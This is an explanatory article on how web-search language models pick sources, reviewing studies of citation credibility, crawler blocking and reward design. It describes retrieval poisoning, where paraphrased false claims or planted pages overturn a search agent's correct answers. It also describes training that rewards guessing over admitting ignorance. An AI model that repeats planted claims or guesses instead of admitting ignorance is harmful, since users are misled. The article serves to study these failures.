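# How language models with web search end up relying on bad sources

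## How does a language model find and choose its sources?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write more text. On its own, it can answer only from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out many small facts. Companies therefore connect their models to web search. A search-grounded model queries a search tool and bases its answer on the results. ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries above Google's ordinary results) work this way. They give users a finished answer with links instead of a list of pages to compare.

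Web search corrects some of a language model's errors and introduces others. The errors at issue here come from bad sources, as when a model accurately repeats a wrong price from an old web page. Misreporting a correct price from a good page is a separate problem.

The model's control over its sources depends on the product. Microsoft offers developers three modes of web search. In the simplest, the model forwards the user's question to the search tool and writes from the top-ranked results, so the ranking effectively determines the sources. The second uses a reasoning model, which is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model can act as a search agent, deciding what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. The third uses a deep research agent, a search agent that runs many searches and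 writes a long report with citations.

Suppose someone asks one of these systems what a return ticket on the ferry to Stane Island costs. The island and the fares are invented. The ferry company raised the price from £12 to £15 in April and updated its website, but many travel pages still list £12.

### Whether to search at all

OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that a model with the search tool may or may not use it, depending on the prompt. According to Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool*, Claude looks up things such as current prices, recent news and facts about organisations, and answers directly when asked about things such as established facts, mathematics and basic science. A ferry fare is a current price, but the model has to decide whether to search before it has seen any evidence, and a fare that stood at £12 for years can look like an established fact. If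 the fare has since changed and the model doesn't search, the user gets an outdated answer.

Consumer products seem to search the web for most questions. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, asked ten AI search services a fixed set of questions about products, software, news and opinion. The share of questions that triggered a search ran from 80.8% for Google's service to 100% for Grok and Perplexity. Because searches take time and cost money, some training methods discourage them. *SAAS* (2026) describes a reward that deducts points for unnecessary searches whenever the final answer is fully correct. That is sensible for questions with fixed answers, but if a fare changed in April, a search that looked unnecessary may be needed to find the new one.

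### Queries and the list that comes back

The model next turns the question into one or more queries, such as "Stane Island ferry return fare". Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches. The wording of a query can bias the results, because models often search for what they half expect to find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the model's own hypotheses, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. Those questions were hard and puzzle-like, so the figure may not apply to ferry fares. But if the model guesses that the fare is £12 and includes that in its query, the search will favour pages that mention £12.

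A search engine can only return pages in its index, the collection of pages it has gathered. If the ferry company's fares page is missing from the index, no search will find it. The engine then ranks the pages it has. According to *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), Bing and Google draw on the text and title of a page, the text of links, and the searches and clicks of other users. The engine uses these signals to estimate how likely a page is to satisfy the searcher. A page with last year's fare can do well on all of these signals. AI search services often add a second ranking step, which according to Liu and colleagues scores the candidates for credibility as well as relevance, though outsiders can see only which sources it selects.

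Publishers use search engine optimisation (SEO) to shape their pages so that search engines rank them higher. Most of this is ordinary commerce. For example, a travel site that titles its page "Stane Island ferry prices" can honestly rank above the ferry company, which titles its own page "Tariffs". Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is a newer version, in which publishers shape or place pages so that AI answers cite or repeat them. Search results may also contain AI-written pages, whose text mostly came from a language model. Researchers usually identify these with a detector, and detectors make mistakes. The worst pages are planted ones, such as a fake booking site with a fake fare, which someone publishes so that search tools will pick up a claim the author knows is false.

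Bad pages rise most easily in a data void, meaning a query for which few or no reliable pages exist. Golebiewski and boyd's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly text that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone could have gotten a new page onto that first page with a little SEO. Voids can also form suddenly. After the church shooting at Sutherland Springs in November 2017, people who wanted to blame the left began linking the town and the gunman to "Antifa" online. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results, before much solid reporting existed to outrank them.

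Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to a second page of results, and language models often receive less than a full first page. The test system in *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), built for questions about recent news, returns ten results per query, and other research systems return five or three. When a search returns only three results, a few well-optimised travel guides are enough to push a ferry company's site off the list.

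Sometimes nothing on the list answers the question. The model should then abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it could not find the answer. The tools give little help with this. When a search matches nothing, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list without an error message, and a model can ignore that. An empty list does at least show that the search found nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that a typical retrieval tool returns its nearest matches whether or not any of them contains an answer, so a failed search looks the same as a successful one. For example, a search about Stane Island might return three passages about ferries to other places.

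### Opening pages, or not

Each search result usually comes with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. Search engines fit the snippet to the query. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026), a project that mines snippets for business relationships, treats snippets as compact summaries and warns against confusing them with access to the page. For example, a snippet might include "Return tickets £12" but omit "updated 2023" from the same page.

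A search agent can open a page to check it, and OpenAI's tool also lets reasoning models look for a phrase within the page. Agents use this option sparingly. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The median run involved 14 to 33 searches, depending on the model, but only one to three opened pages. The snippets were long, up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so an agent could learn a fair amount without opening anything. However, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) shows, in a small number of cases, that an agent can leave a good source unread even when it appears in the search results. When researchers gave agents a wrong hint, the model Qwen3.5 adopted it in ten cases. The right page was among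 its search results in eight of those, and it opened that page in three.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. For five of the six agents, 52% to 64% of errors occurred because the agent never retrieved a document sufficient for the answer. In the rest, the agent retrieved such a document but still answered wrongly. The first kind of error calls for better queries and the second for better checking.

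### Deciding it has enough

Suppose a search for a ferry fare returns the ferry company's page, which lists £15, and four travel guides that list £12 because they all copied the same old article. A model that chooses the fare listed on the most pages would answer £12, which is wrong.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this situation using questions that search agents had answered correctly. The researchers added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the true passage in place. One copy overturned 29–48% of the correct answers in the main comparison, and eight copies overturned 58–73% across a wider set of models. The researchers designed this as a worst case, writing the copies to compete with a single true passage.

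This happened because the agents saw three passages per search, the copies took the top places, and the agents stopped searching sooner. Search-R1, an openly released search agent, went from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9, and the drop was the same whether the copied claim was true or false. With eight copies present, agents gave the false answer 25–34% of the time when they still reached the original passage, and 70–85% of the time when they never did. Deciding when to stop searching is therefore also a way of choosing sources, and often the decisive one.

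Searching for longer doesn't help much. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that useful evidence tends to turn up early in a run or not at all, and that runs ending in wrong answers were longer than those ending in correct ones.

### The answer and its links

The model now writes that a return ticket costs £12 and attaches a link. In Anthropic's tool, a citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references, and developers who want every address the model consulted have to request a separate, often longer list. The ferry company's page could appear only on that second list, in which case the user wouldn't know that the model had consulted it.

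Few users are likely to check the sources a system cites, so its choice of source usually stands. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 people for a month and collected the matching Google result pages in April 2025. Users clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Habits may have changed since then.

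### What training rewards

Search agents learn much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used recipe. The model reasons in writing and, when it lacks a fact, writes a query between special markers. Software runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions. The score is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the stored one and 0 otherwise.

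Researchers call this an outcome-based reward. With it, the larger of the two models in the paper beat standard retrieval methods by 41% in relative terms. But the score doesn't depend on the queries or the pages, so an attempt that got the answer £15 from a spam site earns the same point as one that got it from the ferry company. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the assumption that rewarding final answers also teaches a model to search well.

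The score also treats "unknown" as a failure, giving it 0 points, the same as a wrong answer. If the search has found nothing and the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, so it is the better choice. It would be even at 1%. If a wrong answer lost one point instead, the 10% guess would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 points, and "unknown" would be better. In general, if a wrong answer loses λ points, answering scores higher than "unknown" on average only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

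| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score at 10% | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading rewards language models for guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They add that search does not remove this incentive, because the grading still favours a guess when a search doesn't find the answer. Yang and colleagues observed the effect when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose supporting passage they had deleted. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3–14%, depending on the run, within 100 training steps.

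Changing the reward is harder than the table makes it look. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed reward for abstaining. With a reward of just 0.05 points, a model that had not been shown example searches ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, because refusing is much easier than searching in several steps. A reward that depended on how often the model could already answer each question worked better. With that reward, a model that had been shown example searches was right 66% of the time when it chose to answer, up from 56%, though the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55% to 53%.

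Penalizing wrong answers can make a model abstain too often, even when the penalty is small. A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at one question by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the group's spread. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two answer "unknown", each "unknown" gets +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 10. Yang and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty cancels out in this way, and in their runs a penalty of 0.1 raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79%. Their own method leaves out the division.

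Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent directly for its choice of source. A right answer earned the full point only if the agent had retrieved the original passage, and less if it had relied on copies. Combined with training on example searches, this reduced the share of answers overturned by eight false copies to 29–31%. The scoring requires a label identifying the original passage, which every training question had but the open web doesn't provide.

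## How good are the pages that AI answers cite?

Most pages that AI answers cite come from reasonably reputable websites. In a test on topics that attract misinformation, between 0.7% and 2.3% of rated citations went to sites with a poor record for accuracy, depending on the assistant. By one stricter measure, 27% of citations lead to a kind of source that doesn't suit the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Rankings of how well systems choose sources also differ between studies. GPT-5 came first of twelve in one study and last of four in another.

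### How often do answers cite disreputable sites?

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT (once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims. Fact-checking organisations had already examined every claim, including one that coughing loudly may help during a heart attack. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war and local affairs in various countries, with 20 on each topic. The researchers worded each claim in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who seemed to believe it, which made 600 conversations per assistant. They used the ordinary web interfaces with search switched on, because companies may filter sources more strictly there than in their developer tools.

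The researchers graded the sources mainly with data from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets and similar sites for factual reliability. The data covered about 8,000 domains. The researchers also counted government sites and research publications as credible, put social media in a middle category, and left unrated sites out of the percentages.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Non-credible, Russia-Ukraine war | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site |
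|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 20 | 15% |

The rate per citation understates how often a reader meets a bad source. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per answer, so even a 2% rate put a disinformation site in roughly one answer in seven. An answer can still be good if it cites a bad source. The non-credible site that GPT-5 cited most was the Russian foreign ministry's, and an assistant can cite a ministry just to report its position. Qwen Chat cited non-credible sources less often but relied on them more heavily. When an answer cited at least one, about 60% of its factual statements rested on such sources.

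The user's apparent beliefs made little difference. The share of GPT-4o's citations that were non-credible rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user seemed to believe the claim, but the change across the four assistants was not statistically significant.

These rates may not carry over to everyday questions. The topics attract more misinformation than most, which should raise the rates. But every claim had a published fact-check, and fact-checking sites supplied 16% to 35% of the citations, which should lower them. A model looking up a ferry fare would have no fact-check to cite.

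### Is AI search worse than ordinary search?

AI search services tend to show fewer sources than ordinary search engines, and often different ones. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI services and through Google and Bing. The queries came from topics trending in July and August 2025, questions related to those topics, and controversial questions from Quora. The AI services gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary results. Of all the websites that appeared, 38% were in both kinds of search and 37% were only in the AI answers.

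The number of links depends heavily on the product and on how researchers access it. In the same study, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, accessed Gemini through its developer interface in December 2025, with Google Search connected. Among queries where every system returned sources, Gemini averaged 9.7 sources per answer, slightly more than Google's ordinary results.

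Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries. For any two of these products, on average only 11% to 18% of the pages returned by either were returned by both. The AI products therefore do more than summarise the first page of Google results.

It is harder to say whether the different pages are worse. Zhang and colleagues also used Media Bias/Fact Check, converting its credibility ratings to a scale from −10 to 10. Bing scored highest, most of the AI services fell between Bing and Google, and Gemini came last. However, much of Bing's lead came from links to bing.com, which made up 28% of its rated results and scores 6.3. Wikipedia, which scores −0.9, made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations. Few people would choose a search engine's own pages over Wikipedia for a factual question, so this ranking deserves little weight.

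The same researchers checked for unsafe sites with VirusTotal, a service that combines verdicts from 97 security vendors. At least two vendors flagged 439 of about 125,000 domains. Flagged sites made up 0.23% of the domains in Google's results and 0.42% of those in Bing's. The AI services showed fewer links, but their shares of flagged sites all fell within that range.

On questions about politicians, the AI products did slightly worse than ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Sites with medium or low credibility ratings supplied 10.6% of the sources in ordinary Google results, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Nearly all of these sites were rated medium, and low-rated sites made up less than 1% of the sources in each product. Only about half of the sources had a rating. Fandom,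 which hosts fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, appeared more often among Gemini's sources than in ordinary search results.

The clearer difference is that Google's AI products draw on less popular sites than its ordinary search does. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products also cited government and educational institutions less often. An obscure site can still be the best source, as a small ferry company's site is for its own fares, but fewer outsiders have vetted it. Gemini's pattern is partly a result of publishers' own decisions. It never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, all of which block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini.

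A single poor source can be enough to make an AI answer wrong. Hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview included the false claim that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for traits that AI services favour, using samples of 10,000 pages. Pages from AI answers were easier to read, with an average US school grade level of 14.6 against 18.2 for ordinary results, and had slightly more structured code. In a statistical model, a site's popularity and its number of outgoing links were the most useful traits for distinguishing sites found only by AI search from sites found only by ordinary search. The AI-only sites tended to have less traffic and more links, although the sites ChatGPT cited were about as popular as Google's. Publishers can change several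 of these traits without making a page more accurate. However, the differences in readability and structure were small, and the findings don't prove that the services select for any of these traits.

### Grading the page instead of the site

A rating for a whole website can't distinguish a careful page from a careless one on the same site. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded individual pages. They used 100 queries, 20 from each of five existing collections: shopping requests, factual questions that take several steps, claims to check, debate topics and questions from Quora. They collected 3,996 sources from twelve systems: eight language models with search, three search tools built for AI (Exa, Tavily and Gensee), and Google. For the language models, they counted only pages cited in the final answer, and for Google, they used the top five results.

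Each page received a score from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five concern the page and its publisher: freshness, openness about ownership, accountability of the author, authority of the domain, and clarity of layout, which includes how much advertising gets in the way. In the overall score, each content metric has 1.5 times the weight of each page metric, a ratio of 3:2:

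Overall score = 100 × (1.5 × sum of the three content scores + sum of the five page scores) / 47.5

The divisor is the highest possible total. There are five page metrics and only three content metrics, so the page metrics still make up 53% of the total weight. A page with the lowest mark on every metric would score 20.

| System | Relevance | Accuracy | Neutrality | Freshness | Domain authority | Overall | Rank |
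|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.55 | 4.49 | 4.74 | 89.1 | 1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.43 | 3.90 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 81.8 | 3 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 3.78 | 4.06 | 4.23 | 79.9 | 7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 3.62 | 4.36 | 4.18 | 78.5 | 10 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.07 | 3.80 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 78.3 | 12 |

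GPT-5 beat the second system by 5.7 points, more than the 5.1 points between second and last. It led on six of the eight metrics, and the pages it cited were the most authoritative and neutral. But they were not especially good at answering the question, and GPT-5 came sixth on relevance, just behind Google.

The grades are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. The researchers used those pages to tune the instructions for a language model, Qwen-Plus, which graded the rest. On the same 45 pages, the model's grades differed from the students' by an average of 0.37 points for accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. The freshness gap is larger than the 0.68 points between the highest and lowest of the twelve systems' freshness averages. Averaging over many pages cancels out random errors but not any consistent bias. There is also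 a conflict of interest, because one of the five authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose tool came third.

The "factual accuracy" score is also a limited measure, because the grading model was given the question and the page's address and text, but not the correct answer. A page got full marks if it supported its claims with primary sources, and slightly less if it matched the general consensus.

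The quality of a system's sources was only loosely related to the quality of its answers. On the multi-step factual questions, GPT-5 exactly matched the stored answer most often, at 18.3%. GPT-4o did so least often, at 5.0%, even though it ranked fourth of the twelve systems for source quality.

### Does reasoning lead to better sources?

Jin and colleagues tested this with two DeepSeek models, one trained to reason and one not. These models have no search of their own, so the researchers could connect each to the tools of their choice. They picked Gensee and Tavily, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the three AI search tools. The overall scores for source quality were:

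| | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning model | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| Reasoning model | 75.8 | 74.1 |

The researchers concluded that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The evidence that it outperforms reasoning is a 0.2-point lead, reported without a margin of error, for the non-reasoning model with Gensee (76.0) over the reasoning model with Tavily (75.8). That lead also depends on how the metrics are weighted. When the same metric scores are combined using the formula from the main ranking, the two are practically tied, at 85.4 for the non-reasoning model and 85.6 for the reasoning model.

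The first half holds up better. Starting from the weakest combination, a better search tool and a reasoning model each added about six points, and using both added less than either alone. This pattern remains after the change of weights. However, Gensee has a search mode that does its own reasoning, so the experiment partly compares reasoning in the model with reasoning in the tool.

One shopping query suggests how reasoning can help. A user wanted a laptop that met several requirements, and Tavily returned pages that each focused on one of them. The non-reasoning model used these pages without searching again, while the reasoning model ran another search for the missing requirements. Gensee's first results covered all the requirements, so the reasoning model had less to fix.

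Results from commercial products are mixed. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, ChatGPT automatically switched GPT-5 into its "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the others. But ChatGPT may have used this mode for claims that happened to have better sources, which could explain the difference.

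A fairer comparison tests reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same company on the same questions. Seo, Jeong and colleagues did this in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), as part of a study of ten models and 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They judged 761,495 citations by whether the type of source suited the subject. A forum, for example, gets the top mark for programming and the bottom mark for medicine. Experts in each subject separately rated the pairings of source type and subject, and largely agreed with the scoring.

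Overall, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable types of source, rising to 38.3% in medicine, law and finance. Reasoning hardly changed the unsuitable share, which was 24.6% with reasoning and 24.8% without it for Grok 4.1 Fast, and 31.5% with it and 30.0% without it for Perplexity's Sonar models. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation between models, which suggests that the search system matters more than the model. The model still matters somewhat, since the unsuitable share was 8.0% for GPT-5 and 14.3% for the smaller GPT-5 mini. Because these commercial systems are closed, Seo and colleagues could not separate the effect of the search results from that of the model's selection from them.

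The evidence suggests that reasoning can make up for a weak search when it leads the model to search again. It does not show that reasoning models are generally better at telling good pages from bad ones.

### Why do the rankings disagree?

| Study | What makes a page good | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | Its site has a good record for factual reporting | Perplexity (86.3% credible) | GPT-5 (71.4%) |
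| Jin and colleagues | It scores well on eight qualities, from relevance to layout | GPT-5 (89.1 out of 100) | Tavily (78.3) |
| Seo and colleagues | Its type of source suits the subject | GPT-5 (8.0% unsuitable) | Gemini 3 Flash (33.5%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its site has a high credibility score | Bing | Gemini |
| Grossman and colleagues, on politicians | Its site has a high credibility rating | Google Search (10.6% medium or low) | Gemini (15.0%) |

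The sharpest disagreement is over GPT-5 and Perplexity, partly because the definitions differ. GPT-5 came last for credible sources mainly because about 27% of its rated citations fell in the middle category, neither credible nor non-credible. Perplexity cited fewer sources, and a larger share of them were from well-rated sites. But in the page-by-page grading, it lost points for relevance and had the lowest neutrality score of all twelve systems. A site's record for factual reporting doesn't directly measure relevance or neutrality.

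The two studies also used different questions. Perplexity trailed GPT-5 by 17 points on the multi-step factual questions in *SourceBench*, but by only 8 on the debate topics, which are closer to the contested claims that Vykopal and colleagues used. The product's mode may matter even more. In thinking mode, GPT-5's credible share was 85.8%, almost equal to Perplexity's 86.3%, so a test that used only this mode might not have put GPT-5 last.

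Each study also leaves out part of what a user sees. Ratings of news sites omit most small-business and specialist sites. Seo and colleagues could not retrieve the pages behind 37% of citations. These pages were concentrated among forums and social media, so they expect the true share of unsuitable sources to be higher than they measured.

Small differences between systems may be due to chance. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice under the same conditions, 78% of all the pages that ordinary Google search returned appeared in both runs, compared with 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini. A gap of 0.2 points, like the one between Perplexity and Tavily, could easily disappear in a second run.

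None of these measures would reliably catch the wrong ferry fare. The ferry company's page, which lists the correct fare of £15, probably has no credibility rating, so a study based on ratings would leave it out. In the page-by-page grading, it might lose points for having no named author. A travel guide that still lists £12 could have a named author, and it would get full marks for freshness if it had been updated within the past year, even if the update didn't correct the fare. The suitability test accepts every type of source for travel, so both pages pass. The measures also don't record whether a language model wrote the page.

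## Why are better sources often missing from the search results?

A model can choose only among the pages its search tool returns, and the best page is often missing. Many reputable publishers block AI crawlers, while few misinformation sites do. Search products also use different indexes, and search works better in some languages than in others. In a 2026 test on the day's news, chatbots answered 79% of questions correctly in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in five other languages.

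### Which sites turn AI crawlers away?

A crawler is a program that copies web pages, for example to build a search index or train a model. Publishers can use a public file, robots.txt, to ask specific crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely refused at least one of 63 AI crawlers in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The shares were 23% and 4.6% in September 2023. Popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. Of the 14 misinformation sites that the researchers could reach among the world's 10,000 most visited sites, ten refused no AI crawlers.

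Their main concern was training data, but some of the crawlers they studied fetch pages for live answers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training data, OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User to open pages when a user's question requires it. About 45% of the reputable sites refused ChatGPT-User, compared with under 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose a pool holds 100 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites. If the crawler obeys every refusal, about 55 reputable sites and at least nine misinformation sites remain, and the share of sites that carry misinformation rises from 9% to about 15%. Their share of search results may differ, because which pages reach the model still depends on ranking, and Vykopal and colleagues found few disreputable sites among the citations.

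The files may also exaggerate the difference in access between reputable and misinformation sites. Some sites enforce a refusal by returning an error when a crawler requests a page. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under the name of another Anthropic crawler, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%.

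Newer surveys separately count the sites that refuse search crawlers. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, from a company that sells public relations software, covers about 100 of the most visited news sites in the UK and US. Search Engine Journal reports BuzzStream's results for each crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, covers 504 publishers. The latest IPTC crawl, on 1 October 2026, spanned 121 countries.

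| Crawler | Top UK and US news sites refusing it (BuzzStream) | Publishers worldwide refusing it (IPTC) |
|---|---|---|
| PerplexityBot (builds Perplexity's index) | 67% | 29.7% |
| OAI-SearchBot (ChatGPT's search) | 49% | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT-User (opens pages for users) | 40% | 24.8% |
| Perplexity-User (opens pages for users) | 17% | 18.7% |

The samples differ, so the lower worldwide figures don't show that blocking has declined. Half of the publishers in the IPTC survey blocked no AI crawlers, and only 1.2% blocked Bing's ordinary crawler. Neither survey compares reputable sites with misinformation sites, so the evidence for that contrast still comes from May 2025 data.

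Publishers can't always keep their pages out of AI training without also dropping out of search. Cloudflare, which has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for blocking crawlers, reports in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) that crawlers combining search, training and use by agents make up over 36% of crawler activity. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a theoretical model of what could follow, in which the best publishers block crawlers first and the average quality of the remaining sources falls. Consistent with the best publishers blocking first, about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million.

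### Does a refusal keep a page out of the answers?

A publisher that tries to keep AI companies away from its content, as the BBC has, may still appear in AI answers, depending on the product. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 hypothetical UK news queries to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and AI Overviews (Nielsen, 2026, *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*). According to IPPR's *Revealed*, AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries and Perplexity used it for 36%, but ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT used GB News, a much smaller broadcaster, in 3% of its answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told City AM that the company respects the choice of publishers such as the BBC (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top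 newsbrands*).

A researcher who reads only publishers' robots.txt files will misjudge what some AI products can use, because some publishers also have private licensing deals. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* lists these deals beside the files. The Spanish newspaper El País, for example, disallows PerplexityBot in its robots.txt file, although its owner has a partnership with Perplexity.

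The 21 large publishers that Gemini never cited keep their pages out of Gemini by blocking the crawler name Google-Extended. Grossman and colleagues found the same for Tripadvisor, where a passenger might have posted the new £15 ferry fare. AI Overviews also cited sites that block Google-Extended less often than ordinary Google results did, even after the researchers accounted for popularity and subject. Google says blocking it doesn't affect AI Overviews, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

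Paywalls probably hide good pages too, since a search tool may retrieve only the headline and opening paragraph. However, publishers that charge readers often refuse crawlers as well. The New York Times, one of the 21 publishers missing from Gemini, does both, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its paywall from that of its refusal.

Even without refusals, two search engines can give a model very different results. Grossman and colleagues compared Google and Bing on 100 queries. They scored the similarity of the result lists from 0 (no shared results) to 1 (identical lists), giving more weight to the top places. Google and Bing scored 0.14, while two runs of Google scored 0.86.

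### How well do chatbots find the day's news?

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on news that was usually less than a day old. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they took articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service in its own language. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 five-option questions per service. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers in total.

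| Model | US and Canada | Hindi | All six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself, so its narrow lead means little.

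These scores are higher than a user should expect, because a chatbot can rule out some of the five answer options. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Across 850 matched pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them. The drop ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on fewer questions, to 22 points for GPT-4o mini. The models' ranking didn't change.

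Without search, accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%.

Suzgun and colleagues attributed 38.8% of the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers in the main test to failed retrieval, where the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a page on the right topic that gave a different detail. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are approximate because three language models sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. The researchers couldn't see inside the companies' search systems, so they couldn't tell whether a search failed because of a poor index or a poorly worded query.

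Some of the "wrong details" may not be wrong, because the test counted the BBC article as correct. One question was how much US tariff revenue had reached the previous year "according to the reported figures", with no mention of the BBC. The BBC's figure was $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro found estimates of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion in other sources and chose $320 billion. The 32.7% therefore includes cases where sources disagree as well as cases where a better source was missing.

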